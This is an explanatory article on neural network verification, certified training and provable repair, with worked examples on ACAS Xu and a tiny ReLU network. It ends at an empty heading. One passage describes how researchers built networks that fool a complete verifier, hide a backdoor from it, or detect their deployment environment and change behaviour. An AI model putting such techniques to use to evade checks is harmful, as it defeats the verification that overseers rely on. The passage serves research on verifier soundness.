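# Provable repair, certified training and verification of neural networks: how they differ

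## Networks, specifications and proofs

Verification, certified training and provable repair are three families of methods that use mathematical proof to control what a neural network does. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by fitting the function to examples. Nobody writes the network's behaviour down as rules, so reading the trained network does not show whether it will always obey a given rule. The examples cover finitely many situations, but the network also produces outputs for all the others.

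Aircraft collision avoidance is a common test case. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, advises an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Development began with a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small neural networks, which together need less than three megabytes. An engineer can check a table entry by entry, but can't check the networks one input at a time, because they accept every combination of distance, angle and speed in a continuous range.

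Suppose a neural network that advises aircraft must never recommend a turn towards another aircraft nearby. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) uses this rule as a motivating case. Verification takes the finished network and either proves that no input with a nearby aircraft leads to such a turn or produces an input that does. Certified training fits the network using provable bounds on its outputs, so that the rule is easier to prove later. Provable repair takes a network that breaks the rule and changes its parameters, usually as little as possible, to guarantee that it follows the rule on the stated inputs.

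### What a network computes

Each ACAS Xu network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Two other quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks the system uses.

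The hidden layers lie between the inputs and the scores. Each node in a hidden layer multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The activation function here is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such nodes in six hidden layers. The weights and biases are the network's *parameters*, together written θ, and N(x; θ) is the output of network N with parameters θ on input x.

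A ReLU node is either active and passes its sum on, or inactive and outputs zero. As long as every node keeps its state, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input, possibly plus a constant. A *linear region* is a part of the input space on which one such function holds throughout. These regions are intervals when the network has one input, and polytopes (flat-sided bodies described by a finite list of linear inequalities) when it has five. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of nodes in the worst case.

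Linear programming can find the worst input within one linear region. A linear program is the problem of finding values for several unknowns that minimize a weighted sum of them while satisfying a list of linear inequalities. Solvers find the best values, or establish that no values satisfy the inequalities, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Finding the worst input across all regions is much harder because the solver no longer has a single linear function to minimize.

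### An example small enough to do by hand

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate their method on a network with one input, one output and three hidden ReLU nodes. One of the three is active only for negative inputs, so for x ≥ 0 the network computes

N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | N(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
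| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The graph falls in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 1, then stays level. It bends at x = 1 because the second node switches on there. Between x = 0 and x = 1, only the first node contributes, so N(x) = −x. Beyond x = 1, the two contributions add up to −x + (x − 1) = −1. The network therefore has two linear regions between 0 and 2, [0, 1] and [1, 2].

The parameters are the incoming weights (1 and 1), the bias of −1 on the second node, and the outgoing weights (−1 and 1). Changing any of them changes the function. For example, if the first outgoing weight were −2, the output at x = 0.5 would be −1 instead of −0.5.

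### Specifications

A *specification* is a set of inputs P together with the set of outputs Q that the network must give on them. In the notation of Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, a network meets it when

for all x in P, N(x; θ) lies in Q.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) uses the same form and takes P to be a polytope. This loses little generality, since finitely many polytopes can approximate any closed and bounded set to any desired accuracy.

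For the small network, Sotoudeh and Thakur choose P = [0.5, 1.5] and Q = [−0.8, −0.4], that is,

for all x in [0.5, 1.5], −0.8 ≤ N(x; θ) ≤ −0.4.

On a graph, this is a horizontal band 0.4 high, and the curve has to stay inside it from x = 0.5 to x = 1.5. Anyone can check this for a network with one input by drawing the band over the curve. A network with five inputs and 300 ReLUs can't be drawn this way, so a verifier has to calculate whether it meets its specification.

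This is a *region specification*, because P is a continuous set with infinitely many inputs. A *point specification* covers finitely many inputs, each of which may have its own set of permitted outputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur give one for the same network, which requires the output at 0.5 to lie between −1 and −0.8 and the output at 1.5 to lie between −0.2 and 0. Any point specification can be checked by evaluating the network at each input, so this one takes at most two evaluations. The table above gives −0.5 for the first input, which is out of range, so the network fails.

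The collision-avoidance networks come with region specifications that aviation engineers can recognise. The fifth of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues examined concerns an intruder that is near and approaching from the left. Its input set P is a box with these sides:

- distance to the intruder from 250 to 400 feet;
- direction of the intruder from 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left of straight ahead (about 11 to 23 degrees);
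- intruder's heading opposite to the aircraft's own, to within 0.005 radians;
- own speed from 100 to 400 feet per second;
- intruder's speed from 0 to 400 feet per second.

The output set Q contains all score lists in which "strong right" has the lowest score. Four linear inequalities express this, one for each competing advisory. Katz and colleagues proved that the network meets the specification, so it advises a sharp turn away from the intruder for every input in the box.

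*Local robustness* is the main region specification in work on image classifiers. It requires that every input within a given distance ε of a chosen input x₀ receive the correct label. In the most common version, P contains every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate, which for an image means that no pixel changes by more than ε. Q contains the outputs in which the correct label scores higher than every other label. Katz and colleagues require only that every input in the region receive the same label the network gives x₀. The two versions can differ only when the network misclassifies x₀, because a network that gives the same wrong label to the whole region satisfies the second version but not the first.

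Robustness varies from one input to the next. For one arbitrarily chosen input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues found a change within distance 0.05 that altered the advisory, and proved that no change within 0.025 does. For another input to the same network, they proved that the advisory stays constant within distance 0.1. A claim that a network is robust therefore means little unless it specifies the inputs and distances it covers.

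### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that checks whether a network satisfies a specification. It returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". The verifier is *sound* if the specification holds whenever it returns "holds". It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always returns "holds" or "violated". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that returns "unknown" for every query is sound.

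Definitions of soundness and completeness vary slightly between papers. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound verifier to produce genuine counterexamples as well as valid proofs. Liu and colleagues instead put the correctness of "violated" under completeness, because some methods compute a set of possible outputs that is larger than the true one. If the larger set extends beyond Q, the method may report a violation even though every real output lies inside Q. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) counts an algorithm as complete if it recognises every true property as true. All three agree on the part that matters most for safety, which is that a sound verifier's "holds" is never wrong.

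A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if given enough time, and in practice it can run out. The Reluplex procedure of Katz and colleagues is sound and complete in theory, but it ran out of time on the seventh ACAS Xu property, which covers a very large input box. The ACAS Xu properties are still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 ACAS Xu instances, each made up of one specification, one network and one time limit. The limit was 116 seconds, and a complete verifier that needed longer scored nothing for that instance.

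### Why testing cannot take the place of proof

One failed test is enough to refute a region specification. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simple example in which the function f(x) = x must output at least 1 whenever x lies within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 is in that region, but its output is 0.99, which is below 1. Similarly, a single input showed that one ACAS Xu network violates the eighth property, which requires the network to advise "clear of conflict" or continue advising "weak left" when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left".

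Passed tests have no such force, and the small network shows why. Test it at every hundredth from 0.5 to 1.5, which makes 101 inputs. None of them falls strictly between 0.60 and 0.61. Now add to the network the term

B(x) = 500 · [ReLU(x − 0.602) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.604) + ReLU(x − 0.606)],

which takes three more ReLU nodes. B is zero up to 0.602, climbs to 1 at 0.604, falls back to zero at 0.606 and stays there. The enlarged network gives exactly the same output as the original on all 101 test inputs. At x = 0.604 the two outputs differ by 1, and since Q is only 0.4 wide, at most one of the two networks can meet the specification. A test record that fits both of them cannot prove it for either. A finer grid only calls for a narrower spike with a larger factor in front.

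More inputs make the gaps worse. A grid with 100 values for each of the five ACAS Xu inputs has ten billion points and still leaves space between them. Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues call insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in the continuous networks. They raise the same objection to an earlier verification method that replaced the neighbourhood of an input with a finite set of points, because its results hold only if those points represent the whole neighbourhood.

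Testers can search for violations with projected gradient descent, the standard attack. It starts from an input in P and repeatedly takes a small step that pushes the output towards a violation, returning to P whenever a step leaves it. This finds many failures that random sampling would miss, but finding none does not prove that the property holds. Ladner and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers planted counterexamples so that this kind of search would have trouble finding them. A verifier that reports "holds" on such an instance is unsound.

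A proof covers the inputs between tested points by using the network's parameters as well as its outputs. The small network's weights and bias imply that, for positive x, its graph can bend only at x = 1. The graph is therefore straight from 0.5 to 1 and from 1 to 1.5, so its values at those three points determine every value in between. If we didn't know from the weights where the network is linear, the three evaluations would establish its outputs only at those points.

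A successful proof produces a *certificate*, which ties one network to one specification. Any change to θ, however small, invalidates the certificate until the specification is proved again. A certificate's value also depends on whether the specification describes the right behaviour. Katz and colleagues found 35 networks that violate the second ACAS Xu property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant and much slower intruder. The violations later turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so the property was too strict.

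A proof about the network's advisories does not prove that aircraft stay apart, because separation also depends on how an aircraft moves after each advisory, what the network then advises from the new position, and so on. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) combines verification of the network with an analysis of this whole loop, for two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X.

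Specifications and most proofs concern exact real numbers, but computers round their results. The Reluplex calculus is sound, but its implementation used floating-point numbers, and Katz and colleagues say that their precautions against rounding error do not guarantee soundness. Under the rules of the 2026 competition, a tool is not penalised if its claimed counterexample satisfies the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but such a counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that for inputs very close to the boundary of a specification, the verdict can still depend on the software that runs the network.

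## Verification: judging a network without changing it

A verifier searches only over inputs and leaves the network's parameters θ unchanged.

A verifier returns "holds" when it has a proof that the network meets its specification. It returns "violated" with a counterexample, an input in P whose output lies outside Q. Anyone can check the counterexample by running the network once. It returns "unknown" when time runs out or the method is too coarse, which can happen whether or not the network meets its specification.

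Many verifiers reduce the output condition to one number. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write the condition as f(N(x)) > 0. For local robustness, f is the gap between the score of the required label and the best score among the other labels. For the small network N(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), whose output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 on [0.5, 1.5], the upper limit gives f(y) = −0.4 − y. The verifier computes a lower bound on f over all inputs in P. A positive bound proves that the condition holds, while a negative one means that either the network breaks the condition or the bound is too loose. The methods below differ mainly in how much computation they use to tighten the bound.

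### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method stores a lower and an upper bound for every node and pushes them forward layer by layer. On the small network it runs as follows:

1. The input x lies in [0.5, 1.5].
2. The node ReLU(x) receives a sum in [0.5, 1.5]. The sum is always positive, so the output has the same bounds.
3. The node ReLU(x − 1) receives a sum in [−0.5, 0.5]. ReLU turns the negative part into zero, so the output lies in [0, 0.5].
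4. The network subtracts the output of ReLU(x) and adds the output of ReLU(x − 1). The lowest conceivable result is −1.5 + 0 = −1.5, and the highest is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0.

The lower bound of a weighted sum combines the lower bounds of values with positive weights and the upper bounds of values with negative weights; the upper bound does the reverse. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the bounds on its output.

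The result [−1.5, 0] is sound because it contains the true range, [−1, −0.5]. But it is too wide to prove that N(x) ≤ −0.4, which is true. An output of −1.5 would require x = 1.5 at the first node and x ≤ 1 at the second. Interval bounds don't account for both nodes having the same input x, and in a deep network every layer can add to the error.

The same loss can happen at the end of the calculation. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) counts an image as verified if the lower bound of the correct label's score exceeds the upper bound of every other score. If two scores rise and fall together, their ranges can overlap even when the correct label's score is always higher, and the image then fails the test. Bounding the difference between the scores directly, as in the function f above, avoids this problem.

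### The triangle relaxation

A ReLU node causes trouble only if its sum z can take either sign on P. Such a node is *unstable*. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the node's output h follows a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The triangle relaxation replaces the bent line with the whole triangle between those corners:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle contains every input-output pair the node can produce, plus some that it can't. All three conditions are linear, so a linear program can find the lowest and highest outputs they allow.

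In the small network, only ReLU(x − 1) is unstable. The interval pass gave l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so its output h satisfies h ≤ 0.5x − 0.25. The other node passes x on unchanged, which makes the network's output −x + h. This is at most −0.5x − 0.25, which is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals −0.5. The lowest output is −1, reached with h at its minimum. The relaxation therefore gives [−1, −0.5], which is the exact range here, and proves N(x) ≤ −0.4. The linear program attains −1 at x = 1, so that point is a candidate counterexample to the lower limit of −0.8. Running the network at x = 1 also gives −1, which confirms the violation.

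Linear programs become slow on large networks. Linear bound propagation is a faster variant that bounds the bent line from below with a single straight line, h ≥ αz, whose slope α is between 0 and 1. On the small network, this gives N(x) ≥ −x + α(x − 1). The lower bound is −1.5 with α = 0, −1.25 with α = 0.5, and −1 with α = 1. Every slope in this range gives a sound bound, so the verifier can search for the best one without risking a false proof. The α in α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 and 2026 verification competitions, stands for this search. The tool tunes the slopes by gradient ascent on graphics processors.

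The triangle relaxation is often much looser than it is here. For example, the enlarged network N(x) + B(x), whose three extra ReLU nodes produce a narrow spike, has a true maximum of 0.396 on [0.5, 1.5], at x = 0.604. Interval bounds give an upper bound of 896, and the triangle relaxation gives 92.6. Both are far too loose to prove the true claim that the output never exceeds 0.4, because the factor of 500 in B magnifies small errors at the three spike nodes.

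### Branch and bound

Branch and bound tightens the bounds by splitting the problem. In the version that Ren and colleagues set out, the verifier does the following:

1. It computes a lower bound on f for the whole problem and stops with "holds" if the bound is positive.
2. Otherwise it picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one in which the node's sum is at least zero and one in which it is negative.
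3. It computes a new bound for each subproblem. The chosen node is now linear in both, which removes its error and usually narrows the bounds of other nodes too.
4. It drops every subproblem with a positive bound and splits the others again. When none is left, the specification holds.

The two subproblems together cover all inputs, so proving both also proves the original. If every ReLU in a subproblem has a fixed state, the network is linear there, and a linear program can find the exact minimum. If that minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

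For the small network, splitting on the sign of x − 1 cuts [0.5, 1.5] at 1, the border between its two linear regions. The output falls from −0.5 to −1 on the left half and stays at −1 on the right, so its exact range is [−1, −0.5]. The upper limit of −0.4 therefore holds, and the lower limit of −0.8 fails, with x = 1 as a counterexample. The split also helps plain intervals. They still give [−1.5, −0.5] on the right half because they treat the two nodes as independent, but their upper bound is −0.5 on both halves, which proves N(x) ≤ −0.4.

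One well-chosen split is enough to prove that the spiked network's output never exceeds 0.4. Splitting the interval at 0.604, where the middle spike node switches on, and applying the triangle relaxation to each part lowers the upper bound from 92.6 to 0.396 on both sides. A split at 1 would have left the whole spike and its loose bound in the left part. Designers of verifiers therefore put much effort into rules for choosing which ReLU to split next.

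In the worst case, the number of subproblems doubles with every ReLU, so a collision-avoidance network with 300 nodes could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Real searches can stop far earlier. Ren and colleagues list search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for α,β-CROWN on five image classifiers. They also found that the bound did not drop in 96.6% to 99.9% of the steps from a problem to one of its subproblems. Their method uses this pattern to fix several ReLUs at once and skip the levels in between, which cut average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems.

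A verifier can also split the input box into smaller ones. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, does this for small problems and splits on ReLUs in larger networks. Halving the range of every input produces 32 boxes for the five collision-avoidance inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for an image with 3,072 input values.

### Complete and incomplete methods

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks if its bounding method becomes exact once the state of every ReLU is fixed. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) lists two other families of complete verifiers, one based on SMT solving and the other on mixed-integer programming.

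An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches for values that satisfy a logical combination of constraints. The verifier encodes the network, the input set and the *negation* of the output condition as constraints. If the solver finds values that satisfy them all, the input among those values is a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, the specification holds. Reluplex, the procedure of Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It allows some ReLU constraints to be violated temporarily, corrects them one at a time, and splits a node into its two states only if repeated corrections fail. Marabou is its successor. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, adds a technique from logic solvers. When it finds an impossible combination of node states, it records the conflict and avoids that combination later.

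Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable ReLU a switch a that must be 0 or 1. For the node ReLU(x − 1) on [0.5, 1.5] the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ x − 1, h ≤ 0.5a, h ≤ x − 1 + 0.5(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces h = 0 and x ≤ 1, while a = 1 forces h = x − 1 and x ≥ 1, so the encoding is exact. If the switch a may take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two conditions gives 2h ≤ x − 0.5, which is the upper edge of the triangle. The relaxation is the integer program without its integer requirement, and a solver restores that requirement by branching on the switches. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes tight values of l and u and then uses this encoding.

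Interval bounds, linear bound propagation and a single triangle relaxation are incomplete methods. They finish quickly, but without a search for counterexamples they can only prove that a specification holds or leave it undecided. Most tools run this search, called an attack, first because it is fast. On a digit classifier, Deshmukh and colleagues cut the average time per image from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds this way, at a perturbation size where attacks succeeded on 40% of the images. The experiment was small, and the saving depends on how many specifications are false, because an attack that finds no counterexample only adds time.

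NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, has a mode that scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Randomized smoothing also gives only probabilistic guarantees, and it certifies a noise-averaged version of the classifier.

### How far verifiers reach

The main public measure is the annual competition VNN-COMP, in which the organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. In 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 instances of the regular track, NeuralSAT 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 in 2026, so raw counts from the two years do not measure progress. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for 2026, when the track had 3,373 instances:

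| Tool | Specifications proved | Counterexamples found | Total solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92%) | none listed |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79%) | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |

Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It finished surprisingly close behind a verifier based on years of research.

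SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then computes incomplete bounds, with no branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and on fewer benchmarks. Still, the gap between the two percentages suggests that the additional techniques in a leading verifier mostly help it prove true specifications.

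The networks range from about 100 parameters, in a synthetic benchmark that checks verifiers for bugs, to 138 million in VGGNet16, an image classifier. Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. VGGNet16 has only 18 specifications, which start with changes to a single pixel. The ViT benchmark consists of two vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image classifier, with at most 76,000 parameters each. Its designers made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs are unstable, which makes the specification harder to prove even though the network still computes the same function.

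The 94% is therefore a score on a selected set of problems. Tool teams vote on which benchmarks count in the regular track, and those who propose a benchmark choose its instances, sometimes removing easy ones and sometimes simplifying the network. Ladner and colleagues report a less selective test that gives a sense of the remaining difficulty. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers, all produced by certified training. It timed out on 2,994 questions overall, and on 14% of those about one classifier.

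Commercial software now includes verification for small networks. MathWorks' example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, available since release R2026a, is part of a series on verifying these collision-avoidance networks.

The competition checks counterexamples by running the network, but it does not check proofs. A "holds" verdict counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Unsound answers can therefore earn points. SobolBox, for example, only samples a network's outputs, and its developer describes its "holds" answers as unsound. In 2025 the organisers first credited it with 1,122 such answers. When they recounted and accepted counterexamples that missed the violation by up to a millionth, 382 of these were counted as wrong. In both years the organisers said that a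 long-term goal was for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate no longer applies once a network's parameters change. For example, the small network satisfies N(x) ≤ −0.4 on [0.5, 1.5], but changing its first outgoing weight from −1 to −0.7 raises the output at x = 0.5 to −0.35, which violates the bound.

As with the collision-avoidance advisories, the specification may also differ from the property people care about. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a network to dose vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. They wanted to guarantee that the concentration in a patient's blood never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses follow. A neural network verifier can't express this guarantee, because it handles linear conditions on a single pass through the network and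 doesn't represent time. They therefore used a sufficient condition on each dose: the current concentration plus the peak that the new dose adds must not exceed the limit. Marabou checks this inequality for the network, and a separate proof in Rocq, a proof assistant, extends the result to any number of doses.

The certificate covers only the inequality. The conclusion about the patient also depends on the Rocq proof and on a simplified model that treats the body as one uniform volume. The network also takes the patient's temperature and white blood cell count as inputs, and Sirman and colleagues state the condition with both at their initial values. They argue that later changes do not matter because the condition concerns only concentration. But the dose depends on both readings, so a certificate for the initial values does not by itself cover doses computed from later ones. To cover those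 doses, P has to include the whole range of both readings.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks in floating point

The last limit is rounding, and its effect can be drastic. Consider the network

M(x) = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

on [0.5, 1], with the specification that the output be at least 0.5. Over the real numbers M(x) = x, so the specification holds and a sound verifier may prove it. In 32-bit floating point, a common format for running networks, the next number above 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. The computer rounds x + 16,777,216 back to 16,777,216 for every x in the interval and returns 0. The proof is correct, and every single output violates the specification.

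Trained networks rarely contain such weights by accident, but an attacker can put them there. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what a leading complete verifier computed, and showed how to hide a backdoor that the verifier misses. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), also attacked ordinary trained networks and found inputs that violated robustness properties a complete verifier had certified.

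One response is to round every bound outwards, so that the verifier's own rounding can't produce a false proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that this is not enough. Outward rounding makes the bounds valid for the exact real-number output, but the deployed network produces a rounded output, which depends on the machine. If one node adds x, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216, the result is 0 or x depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. The paper presents networks that detect such details of the deployment environment and change their behaviour accordingly, and all the verifiers it tested were vulnerable.

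Another response is to verify the rounded computation itself. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) studied how hard this is for networks that use fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic with a limited number of bits. As Wurm summarises their result, the problem is PSPACE-complete if the specification can refer to individual bits, which most researchers believe makes it harder than verification over the real numbers. So a quantised network, which stores its numbers in few bits, is not necessarily easier to verify just because it has finitely many possible inputs.

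These attacks use specially built networks or inputs close to a decision boundary, and none shows that typical certificates are wrong. But rounding has also caused disputes without any attack. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine and satisfied it on another. For 2026 the organisers specified which software versions to use for judging such cases, which makes the verdicts reproducible. A specification that holds by more than the possible rounding error is much safer to rely on than one that only just holds.

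### What a counterexample tells someone who wants to fix the network

A counterexample gives a specific input, the wrong output and the size of the error. It also shows which nodes are active at that input, and so which parameters can affect the output. At x = 1 the node ReLU(x − 1) outputs zero, so changing its outgoing weight can't fix the error. At x = 1.5 both nodes are active, so changing either outgoing weight can fix it.

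A counterexample does not show how many other inputs fail. The small network's output is below −0.8 everywhere from just above x = 0.8 to x = 1.5, but a verifier can stop after reporting one of these points. If it reports x = 1.5, raising the second outgoing weight from 1 to 1.4 lifts the output there from −1 to −0.8, which the specification permits. But the output at x = 1 is still −1. The next verification run would find that point or one near it, and a series of such corrections is not guaranteed to end.

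Some tools can return more than a single counterexample. NNV's exact analysis can construct the complete set, which for the small network would be the interval from 0.8 to 1.5. This set describes only the current network, so it doesn't show which parameters to change, how the change would affect inputs that are now correct, or whether any parameters in this architecture would meet the specification.

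## Certified training: fitting a network that is easier to verify

Two networks can be about equally hard to attack but differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two image classifiers with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The first was trained adversarially, a method that searches for the most damaging change to each training image and trains on the changed image. When every pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, this network withstood a strong set of attacks on 73% of the test images, but a complete verifier with ten minutes per image proved robustness for only 1.2% of the 500 images it tried. The second network, produced by certified training, withstood the attacks on 71% of the test images, and the verifier proved robustness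 for 64% of the same 500.

The first network is probably robust on many of its images, but the verifier can't prove it in time. Certified training discourages such networks by running a verification method that takes little compute during training and penalising the network wherever the proof fails.

### The objective

A training procedure minimises a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's output is on a training example. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where yᵢ is the correct label of xᵢ. Training for robustness replaces each loss ℓ with the worst loss in a region Pᵢ around the example:

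minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σᵢ max { ℓ(N(x; θ), yᵢ) : x in Pᵢ }.

Pᵢ is usually the region used for local robustness, with radius ε. Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the network, and training would need it for every example at every step. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the two ways around this. Adversarial training evaluates the loss at the worst input an attack can find, which gives a lower bound on the maximum. Certified training uses an incomplete verifier to compute an upper bound:

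ℓ_adv ≤ worst loss in Pᵢ ≤ ℓ_cert.

A low ℓ_adv can mean that the attack missed an input with a higher loss, whereas a low ℓ_cert guarantees that the worst loss is low, because the worst loss can't exceed it. A high ℓ_cert can come from a loose bound as well as from real errors. Training to reduce ℓ_cert therefore also favours networks on which the bounding method is accurate, which makes the trained network easier to verify.

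### From intervals to a loss

Nearly all current methods compute ℓ_cert with interval bound propagation (IBP). For a classifier with one score per class, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Interval bounds go through the network up to the last hidden layer, which gives a lower and an upper bound for each node there.
2. For each wrong class i, subtract the outgoing weights of class i from those of the correct class. The difference between the two scores is a weighted sum of the last hidden values with these new weights, plus a constant.
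3. Compute the interval lower bound mᵢ on that difference.
4. Put the bounds into the loss. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, this gives

ℓ_cert = log(1 + Σ e^(−mᵢ)), with the sum over all wrong classes i.

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between class scores, and it rises whenever a wrong class's score increases relative to the correct one's. Computing the loss from the worst difference for every class therefore gives an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. The bound can be loose because a single input rarely produces the worst difference for all classes at once.

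As in verification, the subtraction in step 2 matters a lot. Suppose the last hidden layer has two nodes with h₁ in [1, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1], the correct class scores 2h₁ + h₂, and the only wrong class scores h₁ + h₂. Bounding the scores separately gives [2, 5] and [1, 3], so the correct class could apparently lose by 1, and the loss is log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. But the difference between the scores is h₁, which is at least 1. Using this difference lowers the loss to log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31, because the network is no longer penalized for an error it can't make.

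### The interval loss on the small network

The small network from the earlier sections shows what this kind of loss does to a function. Give it adjustable outgoing weights a and b and an output bias c, which the original lacks:

N(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(x − 1) + c.

The original network has a = −1, b = 1 and c = 0. The specification again requires outputs between −0.8 and −0.4 for all x in [0.5, 1.5]. The loss is the total distance by which the interval bounds extend beyond this band at either end. The original network's interval bounds are [−1.5, 0], which extend 0.7 below the band and 0.4 above it, so its loss is 1.1. Its true range, [−1, −0.5], extends only 0.2 below the band.

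If a is negative and b positive, the interval bounds are 1.5a + c and 0.5a + 0.5b + c. While both ends stick out, the loss is

(−0.8 − 1.5a − c) + (0.5a + 0.5b + c + 0.4) = −a + 0.5b − 0.4.

The bias c has cancelled, so the only way to reduce this loss is to move a and b towards zero, which gradient descent does. The distance between the two bounds is −a + 0.5b, and it has to shrink from 1.5 to 0.4 or less before the interval can fit in the band.

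One solution is a = −0.2, b = 0 and c = −0.4, which gives the function −0.2·ReLU(x) − 0.4. Since ReLU(x) lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the interval bounds are

[−0.2 · 1.5 − 0.4, −0.2 · 0.5 − 0.4] = [−0.7, −0.5].

The loss is zero, and the interval bounds alone prove the specification. But the new function is much flatter than the original. To the left of x = 1 its slope is −0.2 instead of −1, and the bend at x = 1 has disappeared. Across the region the output varies by 0.2 instead of 0.5. The output also changes at inputs the specification doesn't cover. At x = 0, for example, it is now −0.4 instead of 0.

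The specification did not require such a flat function. Compare

−0.4·ReLU(x) + 0.4·ReLU(x − 1) − 0.3,

which falls twice as steeply and keeps the bend. Its true range on [0.5, 1.5] is also [−0.7, −0.5], so it meets the specification with the same margin. Its interval bounds, however, are [−0.9, −0.3], and it receives a loss of 0.2 for being harder to analyse. A single triangle relaxation proves this function correct without any splitting.

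In this effect, which researchers call over-regularisation, the loss pushes the network towards a simpler function than the task needs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives a rule for one layer that shows why this also happens in large networks. If r is the vector of half-widths of the incoming intervals and W is the weight matrix, the outgoing half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Errors of opposite sign can't cancel, so a deep network keeps its intervals narrow mainly by having small weights or by switching nodes off. Both limit how well it can distinguish between classes.

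### What training guarantees

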